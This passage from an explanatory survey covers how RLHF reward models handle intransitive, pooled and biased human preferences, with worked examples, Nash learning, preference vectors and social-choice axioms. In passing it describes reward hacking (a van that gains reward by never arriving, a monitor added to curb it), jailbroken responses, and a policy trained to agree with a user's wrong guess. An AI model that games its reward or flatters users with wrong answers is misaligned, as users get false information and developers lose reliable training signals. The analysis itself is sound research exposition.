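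These choices even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if annotators prefer A to B and B to C at least half the time, they prefer A to C at least as often as either. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that this property holds in any model where people add independent noise from one distribution, whatever its shape, to each scalar reward and choose the higher total. Choices that violate it therefore rule out all such models. If choices violate only the cycle condition, they could still come from a scalar reward with a different link function, or from annotators who sometimes answer at random.

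Measuring a cycle sum requires far more than the usual one label per pair. In the 73% example, 100 labels on each pair would give a cycle-sum estimate of 1 with a standard error of about 0.4.

### What the fit returns when the condition fails

Maximum likelihood still returns rewards when no reward fits. For weak preferences, σ(z) is close to the straight line 1/2 + z/4, and an error in a pair's fitted log-odds raises its average loss by about one-eighth of the error squared. With unlimited labels, the fit approximately minimises

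Σ ρ_ij (ℓ_ij − (r_i − r_j))²,

where ρ_ij is the share of comparisons that use the pair i, j. This is a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds onto those that a scalar reward can produce. The fit discards the rest, which Xing calls the cyclic part.

The projection can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. ε is a small positive number.

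| Pair | True reward difference | Observed log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The majority prefers the better response in every pair. With C's reward fixed at 0, setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε. The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B first. The observed log-odds sum to 5ε around the cycle, and the fit spreads this discrepancy equally over the three pairs, so each fitted reward difference is off from the observed log-odds by 5ε/3.

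At ε = 0.4, with 100 comparisons per pair, A wins about 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. A Bradley–Terry fit matches these totals, so B gets a reward of 1.11 and A gets 0.98. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce B about 3.4 times as often as A, even though annotators choose A over B 60% of the time.

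The ranking also depends on which pairs annotators see. For small ε, A would come first if they compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. If they never compared A with B, the data would contain no cycle to reveal a problem, and the fit would put B ahead by 4ε. When Bradley–Terry is wrong, the mix of pairs changes the estimates even with unlimited labels, whereas under a correct model it affects only their precision, provided the pairs are well covered. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) note in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this matters when developers repeat RLHF, because each new policy produces a different mix of responses to compare.

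### Attention that varies between pairs

The log-odds in the example come from a model of limited attention. Xing writes them as

ℓ = d + a(r₁ − r₂),

where r is the reward the annotator would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier a is the attention the annotator gives to the difference, and d is a default tendency to choose one response, perhaps because of its format or position. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the cost, though Xing doesn't fully derive it from that theory.

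If a is the same for every pair and d is zero, attention only changes the scale of the reward. In the example, a is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. This could happen if A and C are long technical answers, B is a short answer that opens with the correct figure, and C contains an error that is easy to miss unless C is shown beside B.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Annotators may split evenly between two poems because the poems are equally good. They may also split evenly between two medical answers because few of them notice that one gives a dangerous dose. Bradley–Terry gives both pairs a reward difference near zero.

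More labels on the medical answers help only if annotators notice the error at least some of the time, because at a = 0 the labels contain no information about which response is better. If annotators have no default tendency, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better is proportional to 1/(a²Δ²), where Δ is the true reward difference. For Δ = 1 and a 5% chance of error, Xing's lower bound is 81 labels at a = 0.2 and 8,100 at a = 0.02.

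Labels also can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies. For any proposed rewards and attention levels, setting d = ℓ − a(r₁ − r₂) on each pair reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. In the example, even rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which reverse the true order, fit. Assuming d is zero rules out the reversed order but doesn't determine the sizes of the rewards, since 100, 1 and 0 still fit with suitable attention levels. A larger network or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity.

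Response time may provide information that choices lack. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the same true difference on the log-odds of a choice varied sixfold between people. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the signed difference but almost none about its size, while response time carried 0.035 bits about its size. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response time may not expose a hidden error in text, because an annotator who misses the error may answer quickly.

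### Cyclic votes on Chatbot Arena

Xing also tested the cycle condition on 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, and its pairs form 43 independent cycles.

Random variation produces a cyclic part even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. To measure how much, Xing fitted the model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets of the same size. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted squared log-odds in the real votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. Only 0.8% of simulations would be expected to reach 4.2%.

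The best scalar fit lost an average of 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for random variation, a tiny fraction of the 1 bit that a yes-or-no label can carry at most. The estimated excess of cycles was largest for coding prompts (8.1% against an expected 4.5%), but there were too few votes for a firm conclusion. The overall result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, and it disappeared when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs.

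The test gives reasonable evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry score for these models, but it doesn't identify the cause. The votes combine many prompts and people, and pooling people with different preferences can create cycles by itself. A wrong link function could also contribute. Because each score rates a whole model, the test doesn't show how well a scalar reward represents choices between responses to a single prompt.

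### Intransitive judgements by language models

There are few direct measurements of intransitivity in people's judgements of text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Researchers have measured intransitivity more thoroughly in language models because they can ask a model for many judgements on the same items.

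Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

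They measured how far choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and subtracted the shortfall expected from random variation. An excess remained for every model and task, even with the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. The smallest excesses are weak evidence because the test approximates an item's reward by its average win rate.

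Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model mixes several consistent orderings. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering, but it doesn't fully explain the choices. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, yet its choices violated transitivity on all four.

Some intransitivity probably comes from poor judgement. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models by having them compare responses to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest figure when the three models that wrote the responses were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected if each preference were a coin toss.

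When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. They also ranked the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between every pair. This ranking had a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with 95.0% for a ranking based on win rates against one fixed model.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found cycles in at most 1.7% of triples, and none in half of its test settings. But it counted only triples in which the judge made the same choices when the order of the summaries was reversed, which probably removed many of the hardest comparisons.

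### Nash learning from human feedback

The main alternative to a scalar reward is a preference model, which takes two responses as input and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Developers can train it as an ordinary classifier. It can represent cyclic preferences because it doesn't have to score each response separately.

Without a reward to maximise, policy training needs another goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible:

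π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′).

In a game where two policies compete to produce the preferred response, a Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such a policy exists even when preferences are intransitive, provided it can choose responses at random.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 61% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a slightly higher reward than B or C. A policy that maximises this reward always produces A, even though annotators prefer C to A 60% of the time. The Nash policy produces A and B about 32% of the time each and C about 35%. If the 61% fell to 60%, each share would become a third, so a small change in preferences changes the Nash policy only slightly.

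Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player, which makes the equilibrium unique. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give a condition for this equilibrium that can be written as

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y preferred to π*)/β).

The equilibrium resembles the optimal policy in RLHF, but the win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4 and β = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium produces A 62% of the time and B 31%. Nash learning corrects the reversed ranking here because the majority is right in each pair. If annotators missed an error so often that the majority was wrong, Nash learning would follow the majority.

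Because the win rate depends on the policy, developers can't score responses once and optimise against those scores. In Nash-MD, the current policy generates one response, and a mixture of that policy and π_ref generates another. The preference model compares them, and training uses its prediction as the reward for the first response. Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, where T is the number of exact updates. The final policy converges, so developers don't need to store and average earlier ones. The proof covers policies with a separate probability for each response, not neural networks.

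In a summarisation experiment, the language model PaLM 2 Large chose the best Nash-MD policy's summaries over an RLHF policy's about 60% of the time. But the RLHF policy narrowly beat a version of Nash learning in which the policy played only against itself. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't establish which approach is better, partly because the preference and reward models may have differed in quality.

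Horwitz and colleagues criticise Nash learning for optimising only the average win rate. A policy that wins often but occasionally produces a disastrous response can score as well as a policy that never does. They replace the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes.

### Preference vectors

Preference models that read both responses together take a lot of compute to rank many candidates, because they must evaluate every pair separately. Their output can also change with the order of the responses.

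Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a vector instead of a number. With two-dimensional vectors v and w, the log-odds that the first response wins are

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the log-odds. If every vector has the form (r, 1), the log-odds equal the difference in rewards, as in Bradley–Terry. If three vectors of length 1 point 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next about 70% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. With enough dimensions, the vectors can represent any pattern of log-odds, and the network still processes each response only once.

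On four datasets built to contain cycles, the vector model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63% correctly. The vector model also scored higher on RewardBench, by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter network and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Policies trained with the vector model beat GPT-4-Turbo's responses more often than policies trained with the Bradley–Terry model, but they also wrote longer responses. After correction for length, the Bradley–Terry policies had higher win rates in all four final comparisons. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a monitor to limit reward hacking by adjusting the dimension weights and the KL penalty during training.

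Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out that two-dimensional vectors can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With any fixed number of dimensions, the same is true for some cycles. This is a serious limitation if several flawed answers form a cycle and one correct answer beats them all. Huang and colleagues add a scalar reward difference to the vector term, so a large enough reward can put the correct answer first.

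### Whether a scalar is good enough

No reward model fits human choices exactly, so defenders of a scalar need to show only that the cyclic part is too small to justify a more complicated method. The tiny average loss on Chatbot Arena supports this view, as do Huang and colleagues' own comparisons on RewardBench 2:

| Model | 2-billion-parameter network | 8-billion-parameter network |
|---|---|---|
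| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Vectors only, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Scalar plus vectors, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

With the larger network, vectors alone gave no improvement and the combined model gained less than a point. Removing a constraint from one combined model raised its score to 71.3%, so differences of this size may partly reflect chance or details of the design. Vectors could also improve scores without representing cycles, because the extra outputs could help the network learn an ordinary ranking.

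However, RewardBench 2 is a weak test of whether cycles matter. On questions that require only picking the best of four responses, a scalar reward can rank the right one first even if preferences among the other three form a cycle. A more direct test would use repeated human labels on every pair among several responses to the same prompt, including some from a trained policy.

The average loss can also understate the harm to a policy. In Xing's example at ε = 0.1, the best scalar fit loses only about 0.005 bits per comparison, yet it ranks the wrong response, B, first, so a policy trained to maximise that reward would always produce B.

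A scalar reward's errors are most likely to change the ranking when two responses are nearly tied. Choosing the worse response does little harm if the two really are almost equally good, but it can do a lot if annotators are divided because they have missed a serious error. In that case, a preference model fitted to the same labels would also treat the responses as nearly equal.

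## Whether annotators share one reward function

Pooled labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if every annotator follows it. Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question. A is polite and cites a source, B is polite but cites nothing, and C is rude and cites nothing. Half the annotators care only about the source, so their rewards for A, B and C are 2, 0 and 0. The other half care only about politeness, so their rewards are 2, 2 and 0.

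The first half of the annotators prefer A to B 88% of the time and the second half are indifferent, so A wins 69% of the pooled comparisons with B. B also wins 69% of the pooled comparisons with C. Both results have odds of 2.2, so under Bradley–Terry the odds of A over C must be 5.0, a probability of 83%. But both halves prefer A to C 88% of the time, so the pooled choices fail the cycle condition and no single reward function can match all three frequencies. Pooling averages several logistic functions, and their average is generally not a logistic function of one reward difference.

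With only two responses, some reward difference always fits the pooled labels, but it can have the opposite sign to the average difference. Suppose that for 70% of annotators A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, while for the other 30% A is worth 0 and B is worth 3. B has the higher average reward, 0.9 against 0.7. The share of comparisons that A wins is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526,

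so the fit ranks A first, by 0.10. With a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy gives A 74% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. The minority's preference is three times as strong, but this only raises the probability that they choose their favourite from 0.73 to 0.95.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need it. Income here is hidden context, the paper's term for something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

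### Lukewarm coffee and medium-length sentences

Dumoulin and colleagues first simulated a single annotator whose preference distribution had two peaks. To test the effect of pooling, they then split the peaks between two annotators, one who liked iced coffee and one who liked hot, and did not record who made each choice. The model fitted to these labels produced lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoyed. Lukewarm coffee does fairly well in most comparisons because the iced-coffee drinker prefers it to hot coffee, the hot-coffee drinker prefers it to iced, and both prefer it to coffee that is far too hot or too cold.

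They repeated the experiment with text. One simulated annotator was a language model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, and the other was trained on sentences of 30 to 50. The annotators compared sentences by log-probability per token, which removes the strong bias towards short sentences that Luce's rule otherwise produces. For each of 32,768 pairs, an annotator picked at random supplied the label. The fitted policy produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's model did.

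In a control run, a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, and this annotator's implicit distribution was the average of the other two annotators' distributions. The policy trained on this annotator's choices learned to write both. The failure therefore came from pooling two annotators' choices, not from the distribution having two peaks. Both experiments used simulated annotators with completely opposed tastes, so they show what pooling can do but not how much it affects ordinary datasets.

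### The fit as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of being preferred to another response. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, uniformly sampled pairs and a separate reward for each response.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best fit assigns a higher reward to a response with more wins. In the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and predicted wins rise with the reward.

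Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator always chooses the response they rank higher.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted reward is highest for B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to both alternatives. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

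This isn't obviously a mistake, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower but stronger support. Critics object that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The ranking also depends on the other responses in the dataset, which is harder to defend. If C made up less than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison, A would rank first. Adding reworded copies of C has the same effect as sampling it more often, so the number of copies of a bad answer can decide which of two better answers ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted likelihood that counts a response less if it has many close neighbours. This limits the effect of near-copies, but developers have to choose how to measure closeness.

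Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%.

### Voting axioms and shared parameters

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) test reward fitting against two conditions from voting theory in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires the fit to give one response a higher reward than another whenever every annotator prefers the first to the second. Pairwise majority consistency requires the fit to return the majority's ranking whenever some available reward function agrees with the majority on every pair. The Borda count satisfies the first condition but not the second, since its ranking in the table differs from the majority ranking of A, B, C.

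A real reward model uses the same parameters for every response, so changing the reward for one response also changes the rewards for others. Ge and colleagues model this by making each reward a weighted sum of known features, and they assume that each annotator's ranking comes from such a reward. They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can then violate both conditions, as can fits that use any of a large family of convex losses.

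For example, 70% of annotators might value each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of accuracy at 5, while the other 30% value detail at −2 and accuracy at 1.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 1.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.002 |

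Everyone prefers D to C, but the fit ranks D below C. The annotators always choose according to their own rewards, so the labels show that 70% prefer B to C but not how much they value the extra accuracy. The fit gives detail a weight of 0.41 and accuracy only 0.24, so D's small loss of detail lowers its score more than its gain in accuracy raises it. The comparison of C and D has little influence on these weights because C and D have such similar features.

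Ranking C above D does almost no harm, because they are nearly the same response. Ge and colleagues' proof has the same limitation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the proof uses two responses that differ by a vanishing amount. The theorem shows that the fit can't guarantee Pareto optimality, but not how often serious violations occur. Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer reward classes.

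Some alternative methods satisfy both conditions. Ge and colleagues base theirs on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the conditions as constraints in a linear program. Both methods use annotators' rankings of the responses, which most RLHF datasets don't contain. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a more realistic setting in which each annotator supplies only a set of comparisons.

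### The reply based on single labels

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well if it fails such basic conditions. They assume that exactly one annotator labels every pair of responses to a prompt. Under this assumption, the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency and also Condorcet consistency, which requires a response that beats every other by majority to come first.

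Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count depends only on how many other responses it beat. A response that beat all the others must come first. Pareto optimality can still fail, because the labels may form a cycle.

Some datasets fit these assumptions, such as InstructGPT's rankings, which give one label for every pair. A dataset with two responses per prompt and one label also fits, but then the theorem implies only that the preferred response gets the higher reward. Datasets with several labels per pair don't fit unless developers combine the labels first.

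The result is weaker than it sounds because the "majority" on each pair is one annotator's label. If a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in the 60–40 example, A beats both alternatives in 36% of datasets, B does in 40%, and the labels form a cycle in the other 24%. The fit then agrees with the recorded labels but often disagrees with the population's majority. A neural network also learns from similar comparisons on other prompts, which restores some of the averaging that leads to the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency they found "largely incidental", a result of the cost of collecting more labels.

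For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose replacing those labels with the majority's choice before fitting. If annotators have ranked all the responses and each response has its own reward, the fitted rewards rank the responses by the Copeland rule and satisfy all the conditions above. Ge and colleagues show that Pareto optimality can still fail with linear rewards. The method treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. If one response wins every majority vote, the fit needs regularisation or early stopping to keep that response's reward finite.

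### What anonymous labels cannot show

When developers don't know which labels came from the same person, they can learn only the pooled choice probability for each pair, even from unlimited data. Different populations can have the same pooled probabilities, and no estimator can use such labels to distinguish them. In the earlier example with two groups, A won 52.6% of comparisons but B had the higher average reward. If every annotator instead valued A about 0.10 more than B, A would win just as often but would also have the higher average reward.

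Comparing more responses doesn't generally solve the problem. If half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of annotators in the second.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also notes that annotators usually have to choose one response even when they find the two equally good or impossible to compare. With anonymous labels, we can't tell these forced choices from real disagreement.

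Strong assumptions about the population can sometimes help. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave each label, but they had to specify how many kinds of annotator there were. The same approach failed in the sentence-length experiment.

Better data is a more reliable solution. Suppose each annotator judges the same pair twice, without remembering the first choice. The two answers match 70% of the time in the population with two opposed groups, but only 50% in the population where everyone slightly prefers A.

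Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mixture under certain conditions, including linear rewards. They also cite a result that choosing the best of three responses can be enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, but that is too strong as a general rule. All three kinds of data link several judgements by one person. InstructGPT's rankings did too, but splitting them into pairs for an ordinary reward model discards that link.

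### Fitting rewards for individuals

If developers record who supplied each label, they can fit a separate reward function for each annotator. A full reward model per person would need far too many labels, so low-rank methods assume that people's rewards are mixtures of a few shared functions:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 V₁(x, y) + … + w_iK V_K(x, y).

The shared functions V₁ to V_K are fitted to all annotators' labels, and each annotator i has their own weights w_i, so fitting a new person requires estimating only K weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights. This approach can work only if the shared functions already cover what the new person cares about.

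*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer to predict a person's next choice from a few of their other choices, given as input, so it doesn't need to fit new weights for each person. The paper proves that binary labels alone can leave an error that remains however many examples the model receives.

The cause is easiest to see with one feature that differs by 1 or −1 in each pair. If a person's true weight on it is θ, the average product of label and feature difference approaches tanh(θ/2). The simplified transformer in the proof can only multiply this average by a fixed number. When it is trained on people with weights of 1 and −1, the best multiplier is 2.16. For a new person with a weight of 4, it then estimates a weight of 2.09 and predicts a choice probability of 89%, but the true probability is 98%.

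Sun and colleagues conclude that binary labels make this kind of adaptation impossible, but they prove this only for a transformer with one layer of linear attention. With enough labels from the same person, ordinary logistic regression would recover the weight of 4. In their theoretical analysis, adding response times removed the error, and it also improved predictions on simulated and real human choices. Response times may be especially useful when there are too few labels for a separate fit.

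Other methods work without annotator identities. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, leaving out which instructions applied to each label. The hidden difference showed up as wider distributions where the two goals conflicted. Penalising wide distributions made the model much less likely to give the higher score to "jailbroken" responses, in which a chatbot helps with a harmful request because the prompt was written to get around its safety training. A wide distribution is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which annotators disagree, or whether they disagree at all, since one inconsistent person might produce the same labels.

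Halpern and colleagues describe a related method that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the pooled probabilities, so the set can preserve the observed amount of disagreement on each pair. But different populations can produce the same probabilities, so the reward functions in the set need not correspond to any real group of people.

### How to combine different rewards

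Recovering each person's reward is a statistical problem, but more data can't determine what a policy should do when those rewards conflict, because that is a normative question. In the example with A and B, developers would still face that question even if they knew both groups' rewards exactly.

| Rule | What the policy produces | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A | 0.7 |
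| Maximise average reward | B | 0.9 |
| Match the groups' preferences | A 53% of the time, B 47% | 0.79 |
| Personalise | A for the 70%, B for the 30% | 1.6 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest the third rule, which weights each group's preferred distribution of responses by the group's size. They prove that ordinary reward fitting doesn't always do this when there are more than two responses.

Maximising average reward requires comparing strength of preference between people, but a large fitted reward difference may reflect only consistency. If the 30% care no more than anyone else and are three times as consistent, B is worth 1 to them, and A has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.3. Knowing who supplied each label doesn't resolve this, so developers would need another measure of strength or would have to assume that everyone is equally noisy.

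Developers who want to maximise average reward but have only anonymous labels face a further loss. Halpern and colleagues bound this loss, assuming that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that annotators choose with probability σ(η × reward difference). When η is large and each annotator supplies one comparison, every method has cases where the best available policy has about η/2 times the average reward of the policy it chooses. Nash learning matches this ratio in its worst case. Maximising a fitted Bradley–Terry reward without a KL penalty has a worst-case ratio at least twice as large. The ratio can be much smaller outside the worst case, and in the example above it is only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29.

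Freedman keeps the two problems separate by having individual reward models rank several candidate responses and then vote. Developers can inspect the voting rule and change it without refitting the rewards. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular candidate. Freedman chose this rule because adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result. In a test with simulated annotators from different centuries, the choice of voters and voting rule could substantially change which response won. The test didn't include real annotators, so it doesn't show that people would accept the results.

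Personalisation scores best in the table because each group gets the response it prefers. It works well for coffee or writing style, where one user's response doesn't affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit it.

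## Whether choices reveal the reward that training should pursue

Suppose all annotators share one latent reward r*, their choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and developers have enough labels to recover every reward difference. Training on r* could still produce a bad policy, because r* describes what annotators choose, and people sometimes choose responses that don't serve them or the policy's users.

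Let g be the reward that training should pursue. If annotators consistently favour some kinds of response regardless of merit, the latent reward is r* = g + b, where b is the size of this bias for each response. The bias is a systematic error, so unlike the random noise in the Bradley–Terry model, it does not average out as labels accumulate.

For example, suppose a user asks a question and mentions a wrong guess. The correct answer deserves a reward 1 higher than the wrong one, but annotators choose as if agreeing with the user added 1.5, so they prefer the wrong answer with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. With 100 labels, the estimated reward difference of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02, so the extra labels only make it more certain that the wrong answer gets the higher reward. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal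 policy for the estimated reward gives the wrong answer 99% of the time.

The usual checks don't detect this. The log-odds still sum to zero around every cycle, and new labels from the same annotators contain the same leaning, so the reward model predicts them well. Even unlimited labels can't separate g from b, because the choices depend only on g + b.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's rewards from their actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that any practical model of how behaviour reflects a reward will be partly wrong. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the behaviour model together always allows degenerate solutions if the program favours the simplest joint explanation. To measure b, researchers therefore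 need cases where they already know g, such as a game whose points they set themselves or a question with a checkable answer.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

When annotators compare short stretches of behaviour, called segments, the usual assumption is that they judge each one by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret instead. If actions have predictable results, then

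regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. Regret is zero if every action was the best available and positive otherwise. Both models use the logistic function, so the probability of preferring the first segment is σ(return₁ − return₂) under partial return and σ(regret₂ − regret₁) under regret.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Two segments each start five steps away and last two steps. The van drives towards the destination in one and away from it in the other.

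| Segment | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people prefer the first segment 98% of the time. In another example from the paper, one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and a second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because only the second car has lost any points, but most people would presumably prefer the second segment.

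When results depend on chance, regret measures how far an action's expected result falls short of the best action's. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas the partial-return model favours the winning ticket.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Regret described the choices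 better but still left much of the behaviour unexplained.

They also fitted rewards under each model and computed the best policy for each reward. With at least 181 labels, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 91 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the partial return model. The partial return model had an advantage in this comparison, because they had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than moving at random.

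Choices based on regret can also reveal more about the reward than choices based on partial return. Knox and colleagues prove that if annotators follow the regret model, unlimited labels on all pairs of segments of a fixed length determine the set of optimal policies, even if the choices contain no noise. The partial return model has no such guarantee, because noiseless choices under it reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either w or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if w is above 10. An annotator who judges outcomes gives the same labels for w = 9 and w = 11, but one who judges decisions prefers the safe action when w = 9 and the risky one when w = 11, whichever way the gamble turned out.

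Noise would resolve that example, but under partial return it still wouldn't determine the constant added to every step's reward. In the van example, a reward of +1 per step fits the labels as well as −1 does, but with +1 the van would maximize its reward by never reaching the destination.

These results show what labels would reveal if people followed each model perfectly. The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognise the best available decision, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know well.

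### Mistaking one quantity for another

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if annotators judge by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, the fitted model gives the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret, so it is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

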